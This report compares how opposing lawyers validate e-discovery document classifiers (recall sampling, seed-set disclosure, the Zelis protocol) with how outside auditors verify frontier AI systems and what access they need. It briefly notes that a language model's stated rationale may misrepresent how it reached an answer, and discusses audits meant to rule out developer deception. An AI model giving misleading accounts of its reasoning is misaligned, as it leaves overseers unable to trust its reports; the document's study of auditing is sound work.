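# Adversarial e-discovery negotiations as a precedent for auditing AI systems

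## How opponents check a document classifier and what AI auditors ask to see

Discovery is the pretrial stage of an American civil lawsuit in which each side must give the other the relevant evidence it holds. Much of that evidence is now electronic (email, chat messages, contracts, spreadsheets), and lawyers call its exchange e-discovery. A large company may hold millions of documents that could bear on a case. Since 2012, when a federal magistrate judge first approved the practice in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, lawyers have often used a machine-learning classifier to sort those documents instead of reading them all. This is called technology-assisted review, or TAR.

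The other side, which has never seen the documents, then has to accept or contest the results of a classifier that its opponent chose and ran. The opponent may also prefer that some of those documents not be found. Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how a party in this position may check the work. Third-party auditors of AI systems face a similar problem, because the company that built the model also holds the training data and the internal test results. The lawsuits are a possible precedent for these audits because hostile parties had to settle in practice how much one could see of the other's classifier.

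### From the request to the signature

Document discovery starts when the requesting party sends the producing party a written request describing the categories of material it wants. In many lawsuits, each side plays both roles. A document that falls within the request is called responsive. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that the producing party must hand over every responsive document, not only the important ones. The main exception is privileged material, chiefly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client and the lawyers' preparatory work. A court can punish a party for producing too little or for burying useful documents among useless ones.

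Federal rules require the two sides to meet early and submit a plan to the court. Many parties also sign a protocol for the search. In *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, Guruli (2026) tells new lawyers to read any such protocol before they choose a tool, because it may settle whether they must disclose their use of technology-assisted review (TAR) and what testing they owe the other side. The producing party then collects its files, searches them and hands over what it found, called the production.

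Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign the response to a discovery request. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the response is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable given the needs of the case, the amount of money at stake and the importance of the issues. This is a promise about effort, with no numerical standard. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), a law-journal article with several authors from the software vendor Relativity, notes that Rule 26 does not address whether a search succeeded. Courts have said little about it either. In 2014 a judge in a large mortgage-securities case wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process."

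If the requesting party thinks the search was poor, it complains to the judge or to a special master, an outside lawyer or retired judge whom the court appoints for a particular task. Judges differ in how willing they are to rule on search methods. Oard and Webber cite one who thought laymen could not choose between search terms without evidence, and others who settled technical questions because the parties could not, or before anyone had asked. The producing party usually starts with an advantage, because courts often repeat a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them.

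### Three ways to sort a million documents

Before TAR, lawyers read every document, or ran keyword searches and read whatever matched. In the e-discovery exercises of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests of search technology, reviewers averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour, according to Oard and Webber. At 20 an hour, a million documents would take 50,000 hours. Keyword searches are faster but can miss documents without anyone noticing. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they had found about 20%.

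The earliest commercial form of TAR, called TAR 1.0, trains a classifier and then freezes it. Lawyers label a batch of documents as responsive or not, and the software builds a statistical model of the language that goes with each label. The labelled documents are the training set, and the first batch is the seed set. Lawyers also label a separate random sample, the control set, which is kept out of training. They compare the model's predictions with their own labels on the control set, add training documents if the two disagree too often, and repeat until further training stops helping. The finished model then scores the whole collection. The lawyers pick a cutoff score, and nobody reads the documents below it.

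TAR 2.0 has no separate training stage. Reviewers start reading, and the software retrains as they make decisions, moving the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. The team stops when responsive documents become rare. This generally finds more responsive documents with less reading, but if the model gives some type of document low scores from the start, reviewers may never see one, so no one corrects the model. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise teams to occasionally sample the low-ranked documents.

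The newest form replaces the trained classifier with a large language model. A lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as responsive, much as they would for a human reviewer, and the model applies them to each document, often adding a short rationale. The lawyers test the instructions on a sample and rewrite them until the answers look right. Opponents used to ask for the training documents, but this method has no training set specific to the case. The nearest substitute is the prompt containing the lawyer's instructions. Ahmadia and colleagues expect fights over the prompt, since it may reveal how a lawyer analyses the case, and American law protects such "work product" from disclosure. They also don't think the model's rationales can replace testing, because a rationale may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

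Validation still works despite the change of technology. People sample and relabel documents after the review to estimate how well it worked, which requires only the documents and the decisions. Maura Grossman, Gordon Cormack and Jason Baron, long-standing researchers in the field, asked in a 2024 article, also carried by the National Law Review, how anyone could evaluate the claims made for language models "both in general and in any particular case". Sampling is still the main way to evaluate those claims in a particular case.

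### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are responsive. The review marks 80 documents as responsive and discards the other 920, with the following result.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Discarded | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that are responsive, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, 40 out of 920, or about 4.3%.

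Elusion and recall have different denominators, so 4.3% elusion does not mean 96% recall, though people new to the field tend to read it that way. Elusion also falls when the collection contains more irrelevant documents. If the collection in the table had 9,000 more of them and the classifier discarded them all, elusion would drop to 0.4% while recall stayed at 60%. Oard and Webber warn that where few documents are responsive, a search could find none of them and still have low elusion. Lawyers use the measure anyway because it is easy to estimate by counting the responsive documents in a random sample of the discarded ones.

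The requesting party receives only the 80 documents in the top row of the table. It can read them and calculate precision, but it can't calculate recall, which also depends on the 40 responsive documents in the discarded pile that only the producing party can examine. Oard and Webber describe an "inherent asymmetry" in discovery: one side writes the request without seeing the collection, and the other side carries it out. Disputes over validation arise from this asymmetry, because recall matters most to the requesting party, which must usually rely on its opponent's lawyers to label the documents used to measure it.

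The estimate is also less exact than it looks. Ahmadia and colleagues work through an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 2%, or 10,000, are responsive. The review marks 8,500 documents as responsive and discards the other 491,500. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten responsive ones, so elusion is 0.67%. Applied to all the discarded documents, that rate implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%. Because the sample contains only ten responsive documents, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 41% to 83%. One side could cite this test to argue that the search was respectable, and the other to argue that it may have missed more than half of the responsive documents.

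A tighter estimate requires reading more documents. A common rule of thumb is that a sample of 385 documents gives a margin of error of five percentage points, but for recall that means 385 *responsive* documents. If 2% of the collection is responsive, a reviewer would have to read a random sample of about 19,000 documents to find that many. A party that expects to find nothing can use a smaller sample. If a random sample of 300 discarded documents contains no responsive ones, the party can be 95% confident that elusion is below 1%. But in the collection just described, 1% of the discarded pile is 4,915 documents, so that result would be compatible with recall of only about 51%.

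Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that qualified reviewers first label the sample without knowing what the classifier decided. The reviewers should then revisit the disagreements with the classifier's decision in view, change their labels where that seems warranted, and log each change. This second pass catches real mistakes, but a few changes can greatly alter estimated recall. In the example above, if the reviewers relabeled three of the ten responsive documents as not responsive, estimated recall would rise from 67% to 77%, holding the estimate of 10,000 responsive documents fixed. A requesting party therefore has good reason to ask for the log, and better reason to ask for the disputed documents. Careful reviewers also make honest errors. In a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack, which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, so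 human labels are an unreliable standard even when nobody is trying to skew them.

### Three kinds of access

Writers on AI audits distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as any chatbot user can. White-box access lets an outsider inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

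*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious recent proposal, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". This access includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it aims for. There are four levels of confidence. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. A typical e-discovery validation report would sit low on such a scale, since the producing party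 draws the sample, labels it and calculates the results.

Developers have reasons to refuse deep access, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing theft of the model. The usual compromise is structured access, in which the outsider studies the model under controlled conditions and never receives a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a few members of the audit team see certain information on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. Courts have long had similar tools. A judge can restrict a document to the other side's outside lawyers or read it in private.

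These categories of access only partly fit e-discovery. The produced documents are outputs of the classifier, so the requesting party starts with something like black-box access. Its access is more limited than that of someone testing a chatbot, who can type any question and read the answer. The requesting party cannot submit its own documents to the classifier, and it sees the classifier's decision only for documents marked "responsive". The outside-the-box material is the training set or prompt, the record of how the producing party searched, and the validation results. The white-box equivalent would be the classifier's weights, which litigants have almost never fought over.

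Ahmadia and colleagues list six rulings from 2018 to 2025 as examples of continuing disputes, and all six concern validation. The parties argued over whether and how to run an elusion test, which documents it should cover, whether it was reliable and how much of the result to share. The list is weak evidence of how often other disputes arise, because an article about validation will naturally collect cases of that kind. But *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) opens with a dispute that also concerned outside-the-box material. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, plaintiffs alleging discrimination in an affordable-housing programme objected that the city had trained its software badly. The court disagreed, but it examined the process in private and ordered the city to give further details of the training.

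The reason is probably practical, since a document classifier does one narrow job and a lawyer can check any single decision by reading the document. Most of the failures that Guha and colleagues catalogue also start outside the model. If lawyers leave a certain mailing list out of the seed set, the classifier may never flag mail from that list. If they use one model for two requests, and most of the responsive documents belong to the first, the model may do badly on the second even though overall recall is high. An opponent would look for these faults in the training set or in test results broken down by topic. The most likely exception is an adversarial example, a document that someone has altered so that the classifier misclassifies it. Access to the classifier might help reveal the change, but so might the original document.

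AI auditors may not be able to do without the weights as easily as opponents checking a document classifier, because a general-purpose model has no single task and no fixed set of documents in which to count its mistakes. Experimenters have tested this by giving auditors different kinds of access to the same models.

### Earlier work that links the two fields

The closest earlier link between e-discovery and AI auditing comes from people who measured the performance of legal search tools. In *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems* (2019), Nicolas Economou of the e-discovery company H5 cited the TREC studies of legal search as exemplary scholarship on the effectiveness of AI, then asked what framework should govern trust in legal AI more widely. *Strengthening the AI Operating Environment* (Hedin and Curtis, 2023) took the idea further by distinguishing benchmarks,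 which show that a type of system can work in conditions like those of the test, from local validation, which shows whether a particular system did work on particular data with particular operators. TREC's legal exercises, which ran from 2006 to 2011, showed that TAR could reach high recall and precision, which gave courts grounds to allow it. The exercises could not show that TAR had done so in a given lawsuit, and requesting parties kept demanding tests case by case.

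Hedin and Curtis offered e-discovery as a model for other fields on this point. They described a draft protocol, a commentary and a statistical handbook for validating document reviews, and hoped that people deploying AI elsewhere would get similar materials. The Future Society, a nonprofit where Curtis worked, and the engineering association IEEE later published the protocol with guidelines, as the e-discovery association ACEDS reported in *The Future Society and IEEE Publish Model ESI Protocol and Guidelines*. The proposal would mainly help the people who run a system to test it, and would be less useful to outsiders whom those people would rather keep out.

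In *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), which has the same limit, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan use predictive coding, another name for TAR, to argue for "contestable" systems, which let people challenge a machine's predictions. They think contestability helps professionals more than transparency or explanations do, because it keeps professionals questioning the tool as they work. But they focus on questioning by the lawyer who uses the software and hardly mention the opposing lawyer.

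*Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (Engstrom and Gelbach, 2021) argues that new legal technology will unsettle several cornerstones of adversarial procedure. Guha and colleagues quote passages in which Engstrom and Gelbach worry that automated discovery may lead to more abuse than human review and be harder to oversee, and foresee "dueling technologists" arguing over how each side handled its data. In response, commentators have proposed compulsory sharing of training data, third-party validation, and even making the other side run the search. Guha and colleagues, however, conclude that abuse is possible but preventable, and they would rather improve the metrics and build shared benchmarks than force parties to disclose their process. AI auditors face the same choice between inspecting the process and measuring its results better.

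Writers on AI audits have mostly drawn their precedents from outside e-discovery. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that AI policy has neglected the empirical literature on audits outside AI, and points to audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, where conflicts of interest have compromised the auditors. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditors, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories. These examiners are normally professionals whom the company has agreed to admit, whereas in a lawsuit the examiner is an adversary and a judge can compel the company to answer. This report works through the e-discovery disputes one at a time to see what each implies for outside audits of AI, which none of these works appears to do.

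## Da Silva Moore to Hyles: disclosure in exchange for consent

In 2011 five women sued the advertising conglomerate Publicis Groupe and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging that the companies paid women less than men and kept them out of senior jobs. MSL had about three million emails to search and wanted to use TAR. The plaintiffs' consultant, Paul Neale, told the court that his firm were "big proponents" of TAR, but he would not agree that MSL's plan would work. The dispute went to Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York who had recently published an article in favour of TAR. Between 2012 and 2016 Peck wrote three opinions on what the two sides owe each other when one of them could run a classifier.

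### What MSL agreed to show

MSL proposed to train the software, rank the emails, and then review and hand over only the top 40,000, which it expected to cost $5 each, or $200,000. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, recalls rejecting this as a "pig in a poke", since nobody could say where to stop before seeing how many responsive documents lay below the line. The plan he approved that February went as follows:

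1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails, enough to estimate a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence. The sample gives a baseline for recall and precision, and also goes into the seed set.
2. They add documents from keyword searches and from their own hunting, including 4,000 that match keywords the plaintiffs proposed.
3. The software scores every email from 0 to 100. The lawyers label at least 500 of its suggestions, and it retrains. They do this seven times, stopping early only if a round changes the number of predicted responsive documents by less than 5% and turns up no new "hot" ones.
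4. MSL draws another random sample of 2,399, this time from the discarded emails, to see what the software has missed.
5. Lawyers read everything the software predicts to be responsive and produce what they agree is responsive and not privileged.

In the first four steps, MSL would show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers had labelled, including those marked irrelevant, along with the labels. The plaintiffs could dispute a label, first with MSL and then before the judge. After the final sample, they had five days to object, and MSL did not have to start the last step until any objections were resolved.

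Peck praised MSL's transparency and listed it among his reasons for approving the plan. But that transparency was only partly voluntary, because he had told MSL's lawyers at the first conference, in December 2011, that if they used TAR they would have to give the plaintiffs the seed set, including the documents marked non-responsive.

### Why the plaintiffs still objected

The plaintiffs wanted the software trained on more documents. Their plan, as described in *Opinion and Order* (Peck, 2012), had two rounds of 16,555 documents each, or about 33,000 in all. MSL's plan had seven rounds, which could involve as few as 3,500 documents on top of the seed set. When Peck chose MSL's plan, the plaintiffs signed the joint protocol but added a paragraph objecting to all of it, and appealed to Andrew Carter, the district judge in charge of the case.

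The plaintiffs argued that by approving a method in advance, Peck had given MSL's lawyers "cover" when they certified that the production was complete and correct. Peck replied that the plaintiffs had misread Rule 26(g). The words "complete and correct" apply to the evidence a party must volunteer in support of its own case. For answers to the other side's requests, the rule requires a reasonable inquiry, and no lawyer searching three million emails could honestly certify more. The plaintiffs also wanted him to test the software as judges test expert testimony before a jury hears it. He refused because the admissibility of an email would depend on the email itself, regardless of how MSL had found it.

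The plaintiffs' best argument was that the protocol set no limit on how many responsive documents could turn up in the final sample of 2,399 discards before MSL had to retrain the software. They said the court was "kicking the can down the road". Peck called their concerns about reliability premature because he did not yet know how many responsive documents MSL would produce, what that would cost, or whether the case would grow into a class action. The need for retraining would also depend on the content of the missed documents, since one "hot" document might justify it, while several that repeated known facts might not.

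Suppose 24 of the 2,399 sampled discards, or 1%, were responsive. Across nearly three million discarded emails, that implies about 30,000 missed documents. If MSL had found 40,000 responsive documents, its recall would be about 57%. If it had found 300,000, recall would be above 90%. A limit on misses in the sample would therefore have meant little without the number of responsive documents MSL had found. But the plaintiffs could have asked for a minimum recall, as parties in later cases did, and Peck's reasons do not rule that out. If the parties fix a standard before they see the results, neither side can shape it to suit those results.

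The plaintiffs then told Carter that the protocol risked missing 65% of the relevant documents, a figure eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Case Law* quoted from their brief. Nobody could check that figure without results. Carter upheld the ruling in April 2012, under a standard that required him to defer to Peck unless the decision was clearly wrong. The law firm K&L Gates reported in *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* that he thought it "speculative" to call the method unreliable at that stage and told the plaintiffs they could raise the issue again if it failed.

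Meanwhile, the plaintiffs had asked Peck to step down. They said that his article, his appearances at an industry conference with vendor sponsors, and his acquaintance with one of MSL's e-discovery lawyers created an appearance of partiality, though they did not accuse him of actual bias. Peck refused in June 2012, noting that they had known his views for months and had complained only after losing. K&L Gates reported in *Plaintiffs' Petition for Writ of Certiorari on Question of Recusal Denied* that the dispute ended in October 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

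Peck had already paused MSL's review in May 2012 so that the company would not have to redo it if the case expanded to more employees. The parties reached a proposed settlement of $2,875,000 in October 2015, according to PR Newswire's *Proposed settlement reached in da Silva Moore et al v. Publicis Groupe* (2015). The opinion that made TAR respectable is thus a precedent for approving a plan, but it contains no evidence of how well the plan worked.

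### When both sides produce

The law firm Paul Weiss noted in *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012) that the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had very little to produce. They could demand a great deal of openness without having to match it. Three years later, the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale were on opposite sides of a lawsuit in which both had documents to search and planned to use TAR. In *Predictive Coding a.k.a. Computer Assisted Review* (2015), Peck approved a protocol that the companies had written together and that bound them both.

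Before starting, each company had to name its software and version, say how many documents it would search from each employee or source, and identify the expert in charge, who had to answer the other side's questions. It then had to hand over the non-privileged documents in its control set, seed set and training sets, each with its label. The other side had five business days to dispute the labels in the control and seed sets, or ten if it received more than 4,000 documents. It could use the irrelevant documents only to check the labelling, and afterwards had to return or destroy them.

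The companies shared less of the final sample than MSL had promised to. Each had to report how many discarded documents it had sampled, how many of those were responsive, and the recall this implied, but it had to hand over only the responsive documents. If Vale's lawyers wrongly marked a sampled document as irrelevant, Rio Tinto would not see it, and Vale's recall would look better than it was. The companies set no minimum recall, and each would keep training until its own lawyers found the figures acceptable.

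Rio Tinto could accept this more easily than the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs could, because Vale depended on Rio Tinto's honesty in the same way. If one company contested every label or delayed the process, the other could do the same. Guha and colleagues note these "symmetric incentives" in a collection of TAR protocols that accompanies their article. The threat of retaliation discourages abuse, but it may also discourage close inspection, since a company that challenges 500 labels can expect 500 challenges in return. Two producing parties might then settle on a loose standard. Peck told the lawyers that their protocol was rather vague, and they added a letter describing each side's process step by step.

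Because the companies had agreed, Peck did not have to decide whether a court can order a party to disclose its seed set. Other judges had disagreed on this question. In a case against the bank HSBC, Judge Cote gave the plaintiff full access to the non-privileged seed documents. In litigation over Biomet's hip implants, Judge Miller found no authority to order disclosure, but suggested that Biomet reconsider its refusal.

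Peck himself had become less insistent. In 2012 he "highly" recommended that lawyers at least discuss such openness. By 2015 he thought a requesting party could check the work in other ways, by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, and sampling the discards. He also cited a warning from Grossman and Cormack that disclosing the training documents offers "false comfort", because lawyers can label every training document correctly and still produce a classifier that misses a whole type of email. The seed set matters even less in TAR 2.0, where the classifier keeps learning after the seed set has been used.

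### A better method that the court would not impose

Pauline Hyles, an employee of New York City's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her and given her job to a white man. She asked the court to make the city search its files with TAR, which she said would cost less and work better than the keyword searches the city preferred. In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) agreed with her about TAR's advantages but refused to order the city to use it.

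Peck relied on the Sedona principle that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The city's search had to be reasonable and proportionate to the case, but it did not have to use the best tool. He quoted a tax judge who had noted that courts do not tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its paper files. Peck added that parties ought to cooperate, but that this principle gives neither the opponent nor the court the power to force them to. If Hyles later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again. He also left open the possibility that TAR would one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable.

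In *Winfield et al v. City Of New York*, the affordable-housing case, Parker (2017) gave further reasons for courts to stay out of a party's internal review. Lawyers are expected to follow the rules as officers of the court, and the details of their review may reveal their strategy. Yet Parker had earlier directed the city to use TAR, after the plaintiffs complained that its manual review was too slow. The producing party's right to choose its review method is a strong default, but a judge may override it once that method is going badly.

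The city refused to use TAR in *Hyles* for two reasons. Its own salaried staff would review the documents, so reducing the amount of review would save it less money. It also doubted that the two sides could build a seed set together after their fights over which files to search.

### Who can see the mistakes

Many producing parties share the city's worry about working on a seed set with an opponent, who can dispute any of the thousands of labels they see. TAR saves money only if the lawyers spend less on arguing over labels than they would have spent on reading the documents. *Da Silva Moore* partly supports this worry. Within three months of Peck's opinion, the plaintiffs were appealing his rulings on the relevance of particular seed documents, as K&L Gates recorded in *Da Silva Moore: Plaintiffs File Objections to Discovery Rulings*. Paul Weiss had wondered that April whether such disputes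 would cancel out the savings.

A party that uses keywords can often avoid all this by giving the other side a list of search terms. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because fear of the legal costs would deter parties from using it. His warning has some force, since requesting parties rarely demand to see what human reviewers rejected, even though tired reviewers miss a great deal.

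Requesting parties answer that only the producing party can see the errors. Anyone can read a list of keywords and notice that an obvious word is missing, but a classifier's faults may come from labels that the opponent never sees. Disclosure exposed such faults in *Bridgestone v. IBM*, where the plaintiff had offered to share its seed set. In 2015, the parties told the judge that some seed documents listed as non-responsive were responsive.

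In *Winfield*, the plaintiffs learned of errors by luck. The city had replaced some documents with blank sheets because its reviewers had marked them non-responsive, but a production mistake left the text of five readable. The city conceded that two were "arguably responsive" and that it had used both to train its classifier. It also reconsidered a sample of 80 documents it had withheld as privileged, and maintained the privilege claim for only 20. It relabelled 15 of the others as non-responsive and continued to withhold them. Parker read those 15 and found nearly all of them responsive to some degree, though most were only marginally relevant.

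Parker nevertheless decided that 20 wrong labels among 100,000 reviewed documents were too few to cast doubt on the classifier. This comparison is weak because the 20 are only the errors that came to light. Nobody outside the city had checked most of the other labels, and the plaintiffs knew of the first five errors only because of the production mistake. Parker had better evidence in the city's private account of how it had validated the classifier and trained it on more than 7,200 documents. She also ordered the city to give the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts random samples of non-responsive documents, 300 from one group of employees and 100 from another. That seems a good answer to both sides, since the plaintiffs could look for errors in the discarded documents and the city did not have to defend every label in its training set.

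### What happens when a source of trust is missing

MSL had promised the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs nearly every label, but disclosure did not win them over. It may have done more to persuade their consultant, Neale, whose firm announced on February 13, 2012 that the process would be transparent enough for the plaintiffs to verify its reliability. Nine days later, the plaintiffs filed their objections. The plaintiffs in *Winfield*, who had no such disclosure, had to rely on luck and on a judge who inspected the process for them. Disclosure seems more useful for finding errors than for convincing an opponent that there are none.

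Reciprocity has a better record, though based on a single case. Rio Tinto and Vale agreed on a protocol, while the one-sided disputes in *Da Silva Moore* and *Hyles* went before a judge. But Rio Tinto and Vale also had less to fight about than MSL and its employees, because both were large companies and by 2015 courts routinely allowed TAR.

The threat of professional punishment was present in every case, because a lawyer who signs a false discovery certification risks sanctions. The closest any case came to testing its absence was in *Da Silva Moore*, where the plaintiffs complained that the technical experts had spoken in court without taking an oath, and so without risking perjury. Peck replied that nobody had asked him to swear them in, and Neale did speak under oath at a later hearing. The threat deters lies only if someone might discover them, and it does little about honest mistakes.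 In *Winfield*, Parker found no gross negligence, but the city still had to hand over the mislabelled documents and the samples, widen a search that it had drawn too narrowly, and run 665 more search terms from the plaintiffs.

Lawyers who expect to face each other again have a reason to keep their word, but there is little evidence in these opinions that this helped. In *Hyles*, the two sides' history had made the city less willing to work with its opponent. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck knew one of MSL's lawyers from conferences, and the plaintiffs gave this as a reason to distrust the judge. Meeting often may help specialists trust one another but make outsiders trust them less.

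These cases would have changed most without the judge. Peck did not let MSL end its review at 40,000 documents without considering what lay below that cutoff. He also promised more rounds of training, "two or five or 500 or whatever it takes", if the software had not stabilized after seven. An opponent who distrusts a classifier can more easily let the work begin if someone can order it redone. But a requesting party usually has to bring the judge some evidence that the search failed, and the producing party holds most of that evidence.

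An AI developer that voluntarily lets outsiders examine its model is in MSL's position, but without a judge. The developer can decide what to show and when the examination stops. MSL, with no judge to overrule it, would have picked a stopping point to fit its budget. The auditor also seldom has a model to offer for inspection in return. An auditor should try to agree in advance on someone outside the company who can order further tests, and ask for random samples of the raw results, including those the company counted as passes. If two developers audited each other, they would have the reciprocity that Rio Tinto and Vale had, but each would have a reason to be lenient.

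## The Zelis protocol of 2026: a negotiated validation test

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* wanted to fix in advance how many missed documents would count as a failure, but Peck put the question off. In 2026 the two sides in *In re Zelis Repricing Antitrust Litigation*, a federal case in Massachusetts, settled the question by agreement. Any party using TAR must test its review on a random sample and do more work if estimated recall is below 70%.

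According to Georgetown Law's case summary, *Pacific Inpatient Medical Group Inc. et al. v. Zelis Healthcare LLC*, the plaintiffs are health care providers who allege that major insurers colluded with the payments company Zelis to underpay out-of-network providers, using "repricing" software instead of negotiating fair rates. The defendants include Aetna, Cigna, Humana, Elevance and UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs describe Zelis as the hub of a conspiracy, coordinating communication between competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zelis, Aetna Fail to Shut Down Health Payment Suppression Claims* (2026). Judge Brian Murphy refused to dismiss the case in March 2026.

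### Settling three days before the hearing

On June 26 the parties gave the court rival drafts of a TAR protocol. Their *Joint Status Report* (2026) listed three points still in dispute: the use of TAR 1.0, the validation of search terms, and the method of validating TAR. The *Clerk's Notes for Case Management Conference* (2026) record that at a July 8 conference the lawyers still expected to need a ruling. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Boal set a hearing for July 23. On July 20 the parties filed a *Joint Progress Report* (2026), which said they had resolved all three points and attached the agreed protocol.

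They gave no reason, but each side may have feared that a judge would adopt the other's draft. That happened to both sides in their disputes over two other protocols. In the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Electronic Order* (2026) of July 22, Boal adopted the defendants' draft on depositions and the plaintiffs' draft on the production of electronic documents, changing only the timetable for listing privileged material.

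Earlier and later rulings on TAR differ, so neither side could have known what to expect. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago*, which Guha and colleagues include in their collection of protocols, the judge declined to impose the plaintiffs' stricter protocol and left the choice to the producing party. But eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) describes a case in which Judge Bates allowed TAR only under a protocol agreed in advance. Without validation, he wrote, "discovery would be a black box".

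The court appears to have entered the Zelis protocol on July 21. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a discovery order on that date, and the parties' August 7 *Joint Status Report and Proposed Agenda* (2026) cites the "Stipulated TAR Protocol" as docket number 261, the number after their July 20 filing. Entry makes the protocol a court order, so a party that breaks it risks sanctions without the other side first having to go to court to enforce a private agreement.

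### What the test covers

The protocol applies to any party, on either side, that chooses to use TAR. A defendant whose lawyers read every document would not have to run the test, even though lawyers miss documents too. In August the defendants told the court that some of them might work that way. The plaintiffs replied that this was "completely new", because the defendants' lawyers had said that all the defendants would use TAR.

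The parties also defined TAR as software that learns from human reviewers' decisions. A large language model that follows written instructions seems to fall outside that definition. A party that wanted to use one would probably have to negotiate again, since the court's *ESI Protocol Order* (2026) requires the parties to confer about any use of "artificial intelligence" to reduce the collection. Parties elsewhere have already written terms for such models. The protocol in *James v. Cerebras*, entered in California the same month, covers logs of how a party revised its prompts, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026).

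A producing party may first run agreed keyword searches and apply TAR only to the documents that match. The recall test's largest gap is that it doesn't cover the documents the keywords missed. If the keywords caught 80% of the responsive documents and TAR then found 81.6% of those, the party would pass the test with 81.6% recall, but it would have found only about 65% of all its responsive documents.

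Search-term validation was one of the three disputes. The final protocol does not require anyone to sample the documents that matched no keyword. If the production later shows that the terms are missing responsive material, the parties must discuss new terms, and either side may go to the magistrate judge.

This gives the plaintiffs a strong reason to fight for broad terms, and by August they had proposed 74 search strings for every defendant to use. The defendants complained that the strings matched nearly every document they had, and that one group of strings would search an employee's files for that employee's own name. The defendants could not begin most of their review until the parties settled the terms, so nobody had a recall figure to argue about yet.

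### When the reading may stop

Under the protocol, a party using TAR 2.0 may not stop reading until the last three or four batches, totaling at least 1,000 documents, contain "no more than ten to fifteen percent" responsive documents. The software must retrain at least three times during those batches, so that an outdated model does not make it look as if few responsive documents remain.

Writing the limit as a range is odd because, at 13%, the producing party could say it had passed and the requesting party could dispute that. The ambiguity does little harm because another test follows, but a limit agreed in advance should make clear whether a given result meets it.

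Before stopping the review, the producing party must notify the requesting party and hand over the responsive documents from the last two batches. These give some idea of what the classifier was still finding. If they are only routine notices, more reading is unlikely to help much. If they include new and important emails, the requesting party can object before the review ends.

The parties allowed TAR 1.0 under extra conditions. A lawyer who knows the case must label a random control set of 2,000 documents, and the seed set must include at least 1,750 other randomly chosen documents. Training continues until the producing party concludes that the model has reached 70% recall and 60% precision. If the party later adds another employee's files, it must label 200 of the new documents and update the seed set.

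### Three groups and one formula

Once a party believes that it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it divides everything that went through TAR into three groups. It then draws a random sample from each:

- 400 documents that the review marked responsive, including privileged ones;
- 400 documents that a human reviewer read and rejected;
- 1,200 documents that the classifier rejected and nobody read.

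The producing party mixes the 2,000 documents and removes any sign of which group each came from or how anyone labelled it before. One or more lawyers who know the case then label them all again. The producing party chooses these lawyers, who work for its side and may have taken part in the original review.

The new labels show what share of each sample is responsive. Multiplying that share by the size of the group gives an estimate for the whole group, and the three estimates give recall:

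estimated recall = responsive documents found ÷ (responsive documents found + those people rejected + those the classifier rejected)

Suppose a party has put a million documents through TAR, with these results.

| Group | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 400 | 320 | 80,000 |
| Rejected by people | 200,000 | 400 | 8 | 4,000 |
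| Rejected by the classifier, unread | 700,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 14,000 |

Estimated recall is 80,000 / (80,000 + 4,000 + 14,000), or 81.6%.

Unlike an ordinary elusion test, this one also samples the first group, so a party can't improve its score by marking doubtful documents responsive. In the example, the second reading rejected 80 of the 400 sampled documents, so the party gets credit for 80,000 documents instead of 100,000. The sample from the second group accounts for human reviewers' mistakes, which a test of only the unread documents would miss.

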